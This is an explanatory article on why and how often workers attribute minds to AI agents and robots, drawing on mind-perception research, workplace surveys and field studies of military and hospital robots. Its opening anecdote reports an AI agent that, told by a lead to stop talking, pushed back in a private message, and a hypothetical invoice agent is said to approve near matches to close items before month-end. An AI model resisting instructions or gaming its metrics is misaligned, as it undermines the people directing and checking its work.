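# How workers come to attribute minds to the AI tools they use on the job

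## What does it mean to attribute a mind to a tool?

Some people who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work speak of it as something that thinks, wants or feels, and some of them believe it. In 2026 a large technology company was running an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks and can act without being prompted each time, in the group chats of more than 20 teams. The agent summarised threads, filed bug reports and scheduled meetings, and its developers had instructed it to be friendly. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel, the agent messaged the lead privately, "as a team member I would appreciate you take this offline". The lead was impressed and posted a screenshot for the group. A user interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) retold the episode and concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

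Others at the company disagreed. One user told the interviewers, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human", and another called the agent's sociability "entirely a veneer". But another team had given the agent a name and female pronouns, and a member spoke of its "soul".

A mind attribution is a judgement that something has mental states such as intentions, thoughts or feelings. A worker who concludes that an AI agent has a feeling has made one. Psychologists also call this mind perception. It is narrower than anthropomorphism, which means attributing any human characteristic, bodily or mental, to something that is not human. A worker who sees a face in the front of a warehouse robot has anthropomorphised it but has not yet attributed a mind to it. Whether any AI system really has a mind is a separate question.

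### Agency and conscious experience

Most research on mind attribution divides it in two, following *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website saw 13 characters, among them an adult woman, a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. A respondent picked one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

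Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. Two clusters accounted for 97% of the variation. The first, which they named experience, concerns conscious feeling and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities. The second, agency, concerns thinking, planning and acting on goals, and included self-control, morality, memory, the recognition of emotion, planning, communication and thought. A character could score high on one and low on the other, as God did with high agency and low experience. According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency and close to a dead person on experience.

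The distinction between agency and experience matters because people use them for different judgments. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they asked which character would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed (0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency). If the same pattern holds in an office, a worker who credits an AI agent with plans is more likely to blame it, and one who credits it with feelings is more likely to be reluctant to harm it. This is an extrapolation, since the respondents were comparing characters such as babies, frogs and the dead, and their answers had no bearing on anyone's job.

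The clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports loadings, which show how strongly each capacity goes with each cluster. Hunger belongs almost wholly to experience (0.97 against 0.15) and self-control almost wholly to agency (0.97 against 0.18). But "consciousness" splits nearly evenly between the two (0.71 to 0.69), and "thought" splits almost as evenly. Calling a chatbot conscious therefore doesn't make clear which cluster the speaker means.

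Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, raised a deeper objection. Each respondent in the 2007 survey had compared many characters on one capacity, which shows how people rank different beings but may not show how they carve up mental life. Weisman and colleagues turned the design round. In four studies with about 1,400 US adults, they asked people to judge one character, or in one study two, on 40 capacities. The characters were at first a beetle and a robot, and later ranged from an adult to a stapler. Three clusters came out:

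| Cluster | Some of the capacities in it |
|---|---|
| Body | hunger, pain, tiredness, fear |
| Heart | embarrassment, pride, guilt, feeling disrespected, telling right from wrong |
| Mind | remembering, seeing, communicating, working toward a goal |

When the same researchers went back to comparing characters, they again found the earlier pair of agency and experience, so the two schemes seem to suit different questions. The three-part scheme can help with office software because it puts feeling disrespected, which is roughly what the agent's private message conveyed, under the heart, and hunger and pain under the body. A worker could easily believe that a chatbot feels disrespected but find it absurd that it feels hunger or pain, and a single score for "experience" would hide that difference.

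Researchers have not settled how many dimensions mind perception has. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) count published models with one, two and three. In their own experiments, with 2,702 participants, describing an AI system as sentient made people think it more autonomous. Describing it as autonomous also made people think it more sentient, but this effect was weaker.

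### Talk, courtesy, prediction and belief

Someone who says of a tool that "it has a feeling" doesn't necessarily believe it. People talk about the wants and moods of things they consider mindless. They are also polite to machines and predict what a machine will do by asking what it wants, and they can do all this while being sure that it feels nothing.

People can say that a tool has a mind without believing it. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that a driver can say a car has "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require something like a brain. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that can lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious". A company may hint at it to sell a product. A survey respondent may say it because it seems the expected answer, and a member of an online community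 may say it out of loyalty. A user may imagine it for the fun of the conversation. Someone else may adopt it as a working premise, perhaps as a precaution, without judging it true. The later entries are half-formed belief, full belief and, finally, delusion. Peters distinguishes the later entries from the earlier ones by whether speakers treat the claim as true in their own reasoning and decisions, and by how firmly they hold on to it against contrary evidence.

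A person may attribute a mind to a tool in order to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out its steps. The person decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and what desires it ought to have. The person then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Alternatively, one can take the design stance and predict that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, as with an alarm clock, or take the physical stance and predict its behavior from its material state and the laws of nature.

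*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer as its example. The best programs were already too complex for their designers to predict from the code, so a human opponent could best predict the computer's move by working out the most rational one. Dennett wrote that this worked whatever one thought about the computer's consciousness. He also noticed that people change stance with their job. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

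Suppose an accounts clerk works with an AI agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. She tells a colleague that it "wants" the order number first, and she types "please" and "thanks" to it. She has noticed that it closes as many items as it can before the end of the month, so she expects it to approve near matches on the 30th and checks those by hand. She could do all this without thinking that the agent feels anything, and her other behavior suggests that she doesn't think so. She shuts it down mid-task without hesitation, and if someone asked whether it minded, she would think they were joking. Treating the agent as if it had a goal has even helped her oversight, the work of checking a system's output and stepping in when it is wrong.

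The distinction between predicting and believing is harder to maintain for agency. In *True Believers* Dennett went further than he had ten years earlier and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". If he is right, the clerk has little reason to deny that the agent has beliefs and goals. But his argument concerns beliefs and desires, and gives her no reason to think the agent can suffer. "It suffers" is therefore a much stronger claim than "it plans", which a worker may say simply to describe what the software does.

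### How researchers measure it

Researchers most often measure mind attribution with rating scales. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 US adults short descriptions and pictures drawn from a set of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, and had them answer questions on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). To measure agency, they asked "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" and a similar question about self-control. To measure experience, they asked to what extent the entity can experience "physical or emotional pain" and to what extent it can experience pleasure. Each score is the average of the two answers, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on experience. Such scales are quick to use and allow comparison across systems.

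Peters notes that studies of consciousness attribution treat answers on a scale as beliefs, although some respondents may be giving the reply that seems appropriate. The agency items are also ambiguous. An AI agent that prints a numbered plan and then carries it out does "make plans" in an ordinary sense, so a worker could give it a high score without attributing a mind to it. Wording can also bias the answers. The 2007 survey materials described Kismet as a robot that "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own" in return. Respondents to that survey made only comparisons, so ranking Kismet above a frog on some capacity would not show that they thought Kismet had it.

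Researchers use indirect measures to avoid relying on what people are willing to say. One is the implicit association test, which measures how fast people pair words. Quicker pairing of chatbots with words for awareness would suggest that a person associates the two, though they may not endorse the association. Another measure is behaviour, such as showing guilt after insulting a chatbot. A third is brain activity. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a finding that thinking about certain objects activated the brain regions people use to infer other people's mental states.

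These indirect measures often disagree with the scales. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, review the evidence and suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while using it and deny it afterward. If so, a questionnaire at the end of the week will underestimate how much people saw a mind in the machine during that week. But the indirect measures can also mislead. A fast pairing may come from films and advertisements, guilt may come from a habit of politeness, and a brain region that serves one kind of thinking may serve others. If someone sincerely says that chatbots lack awareness but their reaction times suggest otherwise, they have no single belief that either method could measure.

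The remaining method is to code what people say, in interviews or in the chat itself. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each, after which three of the researchers tagged the transcripts and grouped the tags into themes. Unlike a scale, this method records people's own words about a system they use for real work. It cannot show how common a view is, and the researchers had deliberately picked people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. They had also asked each participant whether they thought of the agent as a teammate, which encourages people to describe it in human terms. The coder must also decide what a remark meant. Qadri and colleagues read "It has a feeling" as ascribing "an affective inner life" to the agent. They may be right, but a four-word remark at the end of an anecdote could also express amusement, or admiration for a neat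 reply. Asking whether the speaker would object to deleting the agent would have given better evidence of what they believed.

Researchers can now code attributions of mind at scale. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built a measure that labels each message in a conversation for who credits whom with a mind, including cases where the assistant credits itself. They checked it with trained coders and then had a language model apply it. The conversations were simulated, with a model playing the user, and the results changed with the choice of model. The measure might suit real workplace chat logs, but it would still count manners of speaking, such as the clerk's remark that the agent "wants" an order number.

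### Why people do it

In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo propose a theory of when people anthropomorphise, based on three causes. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is what people know about human beings, which they apply to other things when something brings it to mind. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to deal effectively with one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the three researchers, describes this as a wish for control, predictability and understanding. The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for contact with others, and it should have the strongest effect in people who feel cut off from them.

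At work, the theory predicts that colleagues using the same software will differ in how much they attribute a mind to it, and that each person's attribution will vary from day to day. Workers should be more likely to attribute a mind to a tool when humanlike features, such as a name or a voice, remind them of a person. Newcomers should also be more likely to do so while they lack a better model of how the system works, as should people who feel isolated, as some do on night shifts or in remote jobs.

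Effectance has the most awkward implication for oversight because, if the theory holds at work, people will look for a mental explanation just when a technical one would be more useful. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Harris (2020) adds that people are more likely to anthropomorphise things that fail to work as intended, because blaming the fault on the thing's mind preserves a sense of control. A worker might, for example, call an agent "stubborn" after it misfiles the same report three times. Yet Dennett warned that the intentional stance's predictions fail when the design is flawed, and that only the physical stance can foresee a malfunction.

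Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues started from behaviour instead. In an experiment by Nass's group, a talking computer taught and tested experienced computer users, then praised its own performance. The participants rated the computer in a questionnaire, a third of them on the same machine, a third on a computer across the room and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave markedly better ratings, much as people do when a teacher asks them in person how a lesson went. A follow-up with a text-only computer showed the same pattern. The participants insisted that they had not been polite to the computer.

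People apply social rules to computers without believing them human, a finding researchers call "computers are social actors." Pauketat and colleagues distinguish this social response, which is unconscious and triggered by cues, from anthropomorphism, which they treat as an intentional attribution. They note that later work suggests the social response may develop with repeated exposure and may depend on how new the technology is.

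The finding predicts that sceptics and specialists, as well as enthusiasts, will be courteous to AI tools at work. Modern office AI uses language, responds to what the user has just typed and often does a job that a person used to do, and these are the likely cues for courtesy. It also predicts that users will rate a tool more kindly when it asks for feedback in its own chat window than when a separate form does, which could mislead a firm that uses those ratings to decide whether to keep the tool. The finding doesn't predict what workers believe, so a team that thanks its AI agent every morning may contain no one who thinks the agent has a mind.

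The two accounts are compatible, but they disagree about whether seeing a mind adds anything to the social response. If scripts fully explain that response, telling people beforehand that a machine has a mind should make no difference. Banks and Li tested this with passers-by at fairs, shopping venues and a museum, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jackie. Some had read that Jackie thinks and has a "deep mind and emotion", others that it computes and has neither. The first description made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with the chatbot, but did not change how far they thought it could inspire or better them. Seeing a mind therefore seems to add something, but only to part of what people look for in a companion. People do not usually look to an invoice-matching agent for company, so the effect there could be weaker or absent.

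## How many workers see a mind in the AI they use?

Nobody has a good count. In surveys published in 2026, researchers and pollsters asked workers whether they say "please" to AI, whether they could regard it as a coworker and whether their employer lists it on the organisational chart, but apparently none asked a representative sample of workers whether the AI they use is conscious or has feelings. The nearest figure is for the general public. In late 2024, 17% of US adults said that sentient AI (roughly, AI that can feel) already exists. The share of workers who would say this of their own office software is probably smaller, since the question covered any AI anywhere. But this is a guess, and some evidence on heavy users suggests the share could be larger.

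The most direct evidence from workers comes from the first study in a 2026 *Human Factors* paper on AI roles, which surveyed 751 US employees who use AI at least weekly. The study measured how much agency and conscious experience they attribute to AI, and compared those ratings with whether they see it as a tool, a support or a teammate, and with how much they trust it. This kind of study can show whether the workers who regard AI as a teammate are also the ones who credit it with a mind, but it is less useful for counting how many workers see a mind in AI. An average rating of 30 on a 100-point scale, for example, could mean that nearly everyone is slightly inclined to see a mind, or that three in ten are certain of it and the rest see none.

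The survey was also cross-sectional, measuring each employee at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. If workers who see AI as a teammate also attribute more agency to it, the link could have several explanations. Workers used to handing work to a "teammate" may start to explain its output by its intentions. Or they may find it easier to think of a system as a colleague when it seems to have plans. Some employees may also just have more capable systems, which they both see as teammates and rate high on agency because the systems take on whole tasks. The same problem applies to trust. People may trust AI because it seems to understand them, or they may credit it with understanding because it has so often been right.

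### Surveys of the general public

The 17% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, has run since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the newest published wave, from November and December 2024. Polling firms recruited the main sample of 1,099 US adults to match the population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. In that sample, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said that they don't, and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no, and 40% were not sure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) says that the institute ran a further wave in 2025. That wave's results will matter more for this question because the AI agents used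 in offices have changed so much since 2024.

Someone who answers yes to the AIMS question is expressing a fairly strong belief, but not necessarily about any AI they have used. They might have a robot in a laboratory in mind and think of the chatbot at work as just a search tool. The question also concerns feeling, so it misses workers who think that their AI agent has plans and intentions but no feelings. Only 19% of respondents, or about 209 people, said that they work with AI, and Pauketat and colleagues do not report how those people answered the question about sentience. Anyone could work this out from the published data, but with a group that small the margin of error would be around five percentage points either way.

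A better-known survey found a much higher figure. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and Steve Fleming of University College London asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness. Two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. Colombatto concluded that most of the general public already see AI as conscious. The researchers also asked about other mental states, such as making plans, reasoning and feeling emotions, and about how often people used ChatGPT.

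That conclusion goes too far. "Some degree" covers both a person who suspects that ChatGPT is faintly aware and one who is convinced that it has a rich inner life. The AIMS respondents had to choose between yes, no and not sure when asked whether sentient AI exists, and only 17% chose yes. Another 38% were not sure, so 55% did not rule it out, which is not far from two-thirds. The two surveys are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because many Americans who won't say that AI has feelings won't rule it out either.

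The word "consciousness" probably also raised the figure. People use it for both thinking and feeling, so a respondent could have attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT because it reasons well. When Ladak and colleagues asked about pain and pleasure instead, participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock.

AI researchers, who work closely with AI, have answered a direct question about whether it will have feelings in the future. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates put the probability of AI having subjective experience by 2034 at 25–30%. A researcher could give that answer and still be sure that the AI they use today feels nothing.

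*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people interact with AI, points out that people are not always aware that they are attributing a mind to AI. All of these surveys may therefore also undercount the workers who do so, and nobody knows by how many.

### Does using AI more lead people to see a mind in it?

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. This may be their most important result for employers, many of whom are trying to get staff to use AI more. If using AI causes people to see a mind in it, more workers should do so as AI spreads through offices, whatever firms call it.

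Colombatto favours that reading, saying that the results show how "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very different from us has a mind. This is plausible, because fluent conversation was until recently a reliable sign of a person. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as their use increased. People who already suspected that ChatGPT had a mind may have found it better company and so used it more. Or something else, such as loneliness or enthusiasm for technology, may have led people both to use ChatGPT more and to see a mind in it. The University of Waterloo lists changes within the same people over time among the questions for future research.

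The theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo gives some reason to expect the opposite, that users will see less of a mind in a chatbot as they learn what it can and can't do. Both effects could occur. One new user might be impressed by the conversation at first and become more sceptical after seeing the same mistake repeatedly, while another might grow attached.

The AIMS researchers happen to have data that bear on this. Alongside their representative sample they surveyed 1,510 US adults through Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to recruit paid participants. The Prolific users knew AI much better and saw less of a mind in it:

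| | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Believe sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believe they do not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Average score for mind perception | 45.6 | 40.6 |

People with more exposure to AI, meaning they read and watched more material about it, tended to score higher on mind perception. Based on exposure alone, the Prolific users should have scored about a point above the representative sample, but they scored five points below it. Something else about people who sign up to Prolific must have outweighed their exposure. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and less religious, among other differences, but Pauketat and colleagues could not explain most of the gap with the traits they examined.

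This is a good reason to distrust any simple comparison of heavy and light users, including Colombatto and Fleming's. People who choose to use AI heavily differ from others in ways researchers have not managed to measure, and those differences can be large enough to reverse the result. This also matters for experiments on mind attribution. Many recruit through Prolific, and their participants may start out more sceptical than the workforce the results are meant to describe.

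Studying workers could show more clearly than studying the general public whether using AI causes people to attribute a mind to it, because employers often decide how much their workers use AI, while people at home choose for themselves. If a firm introduced an AI agent in some teams a few months before others, and asked everyone the same questions before and after, the teams' prior beliefs could not explain who got the agent first. A rise in mind attribution among the early teams would be decent evidence that use causes it.

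### How often organisations call AI a colleague

Much more is known about what employers call their AI. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The paper's main purpose was to test experimentally whether such labels change how managers check work, but its survey seems to be the first systematic count of the practice.

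The numbers measure role presentation, or what an organisation calls its AI. They don't measure how the managers themselves regard the system, much less whether they think it has a mind. A senior executive at a logistics company told the researchers that one agent was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. This describes the agent's place in the organisation, and the executive could have said the same about a system they believed had no mind.

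Wiles and colleagues also describe an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which manages the general ledger, has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. A finance department could keep up that joke for years without anyone believing that the software has feelings about its reviews.

In the survey, 31% of managers said their leaders position AI as a teammate or employee. That figure can include managers who reject the idea themselves. Coverage of the survey has blurred this distinction. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly a third of managers "framed AI as a teammate or employee", and MIT IDE, a digital economy research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that 31% of respondents "already frame AI" this way.

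Some of the managers evidently have doubts about AI employees. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants how comfortable they were with the idea. Among those who had reviewed work from an "AI tool" and whose organisations had no agents on their charts, 57% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with having an AI agent on the chart. In organisations that already had agents on their charts, comfort with having them there was nine points higher, but still below half. So many managers have not fully accepted the "employee" label even where it is official, and accepting it would require much less than believing that the agent thinks or feels.

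The sample probably leans towards employers that are keen on AI, so the figure for all US workplaces would be lower than 23%. Wiles and colleagues recruited through a professional expert network and admitted only private-sector managers with at least two years' experience who regularly review documents. About 60% had graduate degrees. The 23% is also a share of managers rather than firms, which gives more weight to large firms because they employ more managers. Agents on charts were most common in large firms and in technology and financial services. The researchers cite earlier estimates that between 23% and 35% of organisations had adopted AI agents at all, and it's unlikely that nearly all of those adopters had also drawn up new charts. But adoption has been growing quickly, so the practice may have become more common since the survey.

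In the same data, managers whose leaders described AI in employee-like terms were more optimistic about it and keener to adopt it, but they also worried more about their own jobs and had less trust in how their organisation would use AI. Someone who hears that the new system is an "employee" may reasonably conclude that it could take their job. That worry depends on what the system can do and what management intends to do with it. A worker could feel it strongly without attributing any mental state to the system, so this pattern bears only loosely on whether workers believe AI has a mind.

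### What a "please" is worth

Most of the widely reported figures on workers and humanlike AI come from polls about manners. Scripps News covered one in which 86% of 2,000 US office workers said they use "please" and "thank you" with AI, 27% of them every time. Talker Research ran the poll in March 2026, and TripleTen, a company that sells online technology courses, paid for it. TripleTen benefits if people believe that addressing AI takes skill. Commenting on the results, its spokesperson said that AI has "what you could call functional emotions" and that the most effective users have worked this out. This doesn't make the 86% wrong, and a survey by academics found a similar figure. But a sponsor that wants press coverage will tend to choose questions with entertaining answers, and TripleTen had no particular reason to ask whether the polite respondents thought the AI had a mind.

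The respondents' reasons are more informative than the percentage. One said that AI is more likely to respond correctly to a prompt that includes "please", even when the prompt isn't very good. Another didn't want to get into the habit of rudeness, in case it carried over to people. A third hoped that AI would learn manners from the example. Someone else wanted to be in favour "when our robot overlords take over", which was presumably a joke and in any case was about what AI might become. None of the quoted respondents said that rudeness would hurt the AI's feelings. Others may have said so, since the poll's organisers chose which answers to publish, but the published answers show that people can be polite to AI for reasons unrelated to its mind. Experiments by Nass and his colleagues had already shown that people are polite to computers while denying that they are.

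Dobson (2026), in *AI is my best friend in my work*, reports that Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury surveyed 1,545 US knowledge workers who use AI regularly. They found that 78% used polite terms with AI, but only 28% described it with humanlike analogies such as "teammate", "friend" or "personal assistant" rather than words like "tool" or "platform". At least half of the workers were therefore polite to AI but didn't describe it in human terms. This makes politeness a poor guide to how people describe AI, and an even poorer guide to what they believe about it.

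The 28% figure is a generous count of people who see AI as humanlike. "Personal assistant" has been a standard name for a kind of software for years, so a worker who uses the phrase may only be naming the type of program. "Friend" may be stronger evidence that a worker sees AI as humanlike. The figure would be more useful if we knew how many workers chose each word, and whether those who chose "friend" thought the friendship was mutual.

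Talker Research also found that 64% of its respondents said they would likely consider AI a coworker someday if it could ever replicate the qualities of their human coworkers. Someone certain that AI will never have those qualities could still agree. Executives were much more likely to agree (81%) than staff (39%). Since 60% of the sample described themselves as managers, executives or founders, a poll of ordinary office workers would probably have produced a much lower total. On a question about the present, 41% found it easier to address AI like a tool and 23% like a human being, though which manner comes more easily doesn't necessarily show whether someone believes AI has a mind.

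Hadley and Wright's other findings are harder to explain as politeness. They adapted a questionnaire that measures what people get from their human colleagues, and found that 74% of the workers used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support. Half used it for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% used it for emotional support and coping with stress. One human resources employee said "AI is my best friend in my work", and a manager said it "makes me feel heard and important". Hadley takes the results to mean that many people think of AI as "much more human-like than machine-like".

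She may be right about some of them. People who turn to AI for comfort have more reason than most to wonder whether it cares about them, and Epley and his colleagues' theory predicts that lonely people will be especially inclined to see a mind. In this sample, 52% felt moderately or highly lonely at work. But the questionnaire measured what AI does for workers, and people can take comfort from something whether or not they think it has a mind, as they do from diaries, novels and pets. The manager could likewise feel heard without believing that the AI has a mind. Another participant called the relationship a "false friendship", which suggests that this worker valued the company, or once had, but did not think it was real.

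## What have field studies of robots at work found?

People who work beside robots often name them, coax them and swear at them, and occasionally hold funerals for them. In the one major study in which every worker was asked to define a robot, all of them described it as a tool or a machine. Researchers mostly watch people at work and interview them, so their evidence covers names, feelings and ways of talking, but rarely includes workers' statements of what they believe about a robot's mind.

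### Robots that take the blast

Soldiers who dispose of bombs have unusually good reason to care about a robot, because when it breaks down, one of them may have to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the bomb. For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 of these specialists, 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the US military. Their robots looked nothing like a person or an animal, and the operators drove them by remote control. Carpenter asked them in a questionnaire what a robot is, and every answer used at least one of the words "tool", "device", "machine" and "mechanical".

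Many of the soldiers had nevertheless named their robots. One sergeant's team called theirs Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Carpenter changed the names of both the soldiers and the robots, because the field was so small that a robot's name could have identified its operator. Another team slept in its truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle, and a junior member named it Danielle "so he'd have a woman to cuddle with at night". The soldier who told this story said the names were a way to be funny and keep up morale.

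Press coverage exaggerated such stories. Holland Michel's *The Professor of Robot Love* introduced an interview with Carpenter with the claim that soldiers "even fall in love with their robots", but Carpenter explained in the interview that the soldier behind the claim had been joking. Whether a robot got a name also depended on the team, so a name may reveal more about the team than about what its members think of the robot. One navy man had served in a younger, larger team that named some of its robots and in an older team that didn't, where "it just kind of never came up".

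Soldiers' grief over lost robots is harder to dismiss. The same navy man described a "rush of feelings" after an explosion destroyed his robot. He was angry at losing it and a little melancholy about "a robot that's given its life to save you". Then he reminded himself that it was "just a machine, a tool", said he was happy that it had taken the blast instead of the team, and finished with "Poor little fella." An air force sergeant said that losing a robot was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded, but that he still felt "a sense of loss". After a bomb went off on a friend's robot, a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Some soldiers even told Carpenter that they had held a funeral, according to Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*.

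A soldier can feel all this without attributing a mind to the robot. Losing the robot meant losing protection and, as Elly's operator pointed out, having to learn the quirks of a replacement. The navy man credited the robot with something like a sacrifice when he spoke of it giving its life, but he took the remark back almost at once. The sign expressing the robot's grievance was a joke at the friend's expense.

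Carpenter noticed that the soldiers tended to personify their robots on purpose and with humour. They freely admitted to sweet-talking a robot, whereas the computer users in Nass's experiments denied being polite to a machine.

Some operators thought a robot's movements showed the personality of the person steering it. A marine said that he could tell "the attitudes of the operator behind the robots by how it works". This was a reasonable inference because a colleague was steering the machine, but it is weak evidence about how people regard robots that steer themselves. Other operators described the robot as an extension of their own hands.

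Janet Vertesi studied the team that runs the Mars rovers. *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) cites her work as showing that the rover's users saw it as a social actor and identified with its particular abilities, although its designers had given it very few social features. So people can feel close to a robot even when it is on another planet. But identifying with a machine is different from thinking it has a mind of its own, and people who feel that a rover is part of their own body may have less reason to imagine a second mind inside it.

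Carpenter worried that soldiers would be slow to risk a robot they were attached to, because emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making". Her interviews give little support to this. The soldiers told her that the danger to a robot did not change their decisions, and one called robots "expendable". Elly's operator said it was much better to blow up a robot than a human being, and that his unit had spares. But these people were assessing their own judgement, in a profession that prizes it, and they could easily have missed a few seconds' hesitation. Mission records showing how readily teams risked a favourite robot compared with a new one would be better evidence. Laboratory studies of switching robots off have looked for hesitation directly.

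### The same robot on different wards

People's reactions to a hospital robot called TUG depended heavily on their work. TUG is a box-like machine that carries supplies between wards, rides the lifts by itself and announces its arrival aloud. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) used ethnographic data from a hospital to examine how staff responded to an autonomous delivery robot of this kind. Staff on the post-natal ward loved it. One called it "my buddy" and added, "I like him a lot." On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff recalled telling it to "shut the hell up" during a phone call and threatening to kick it in the camera. Some staff did kick it. These remarks come from a press account of the research, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*

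In Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi says that staff on a cancer ward cursed a transport robot, while staff on a maternity ward decorated it and sang to it. She thinks the cancer ward staff were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto the machine.

The units differed in more than stress. The robot couldn't tell whether it was a good time to interrupt, so it interrupted at bad times more often on a busy ward. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that the post-natal unit had fewer critical situations and less multitasking, and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. The post-natal staff therefore had less reason to resent the interruptions and could fit the robot into their work more easily. Because these conditions occurred together, the comparison can't show which mattered most. A hospital could learn more by silencing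 the robot's announcements on one busy ward and changing nothing else.

The wards clearly differed in how much they liked the robot, but less clearly in how much of a mind they saw in it. Asking a robot "Can't you see I'm on the phone?" treats it as something that can see and ought to care. Interviewees said that they felt "disrespected", and one complained that TUG lacked "the manners we teach our children". Taken literally, these complaints attribute more of a mind to the robot than calling it "my buddy" does, since being disrespectful requires some grasp of what other people want. Judging by affection alone would therefore suggest, perhaps wrongly, that the oncology staff saw TUG as a mere machine.

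But the complaints needn't be literal. People also shout at printers, and the oncology staff may have been objecting precisely because the robot could not detect that they were busy. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory predicts that people will tend to explain an obstructive, unpredictable machine's behavior by attributing a mind to it, and TUG on a crowded ward fits that description. Apparently nobody asked the staff whether they thought the robot was being rude intentionally.

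A Swedish study found that opinions of a robot could change within a single ward. In 2011 Sara Ljungblad and her colleagues brought a lime-green robot called RobCab into an orthopaedic ward to carry blood samples. Ljungblad told Scienceline that the nurses at first saw it as an alien object and a potential obstacle. It reacted slowly to people in its path, which caused traffic jams, and staff began to keep their distance. But it relieved them of a chore and left them more time for patients. They came to accept it, and one nurse nicknamed it "Kermit".

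Ljungblad and her colleagues reported that people at the hospital thought of the robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a colleague. Sauppé and Mutlu, summarizing the study, link these views to how familiar people were with the robot. Even "colleague" is a role perception (how a worker personally regards the system) and needn't imply that the worker thinks the robot has a mind.

In these hospitals, people's warmth towards a robot seems to have depended on what it did for them and the trouble it caused them. A neonatal nurse in San Francisco told KFF Health News that the hospital's Tugs were helpful but "kind of a pain". Two of them would sometimes get stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass, which the nurses called a "Tug of war". The nurse also worried that the robots were taking people's jobs. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* reports on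 research by Roger Søraa at a Norwegian hospital. The transport robots there were plain boxes and could also be annoying, but Søraa said people still socialised with them and found "social qualities in them".

Workers who depend on a robot don't always grow fond of it. Bomb-disposal teams relied on their robots for their lives, but one army sergeant told Carpenter that if he and his colleagues felt anything towards a robot, "it would be anger and frustration". His robots kept losing radio contact, and sometimes one would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find.

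### Operators and mechanics on the factory floor

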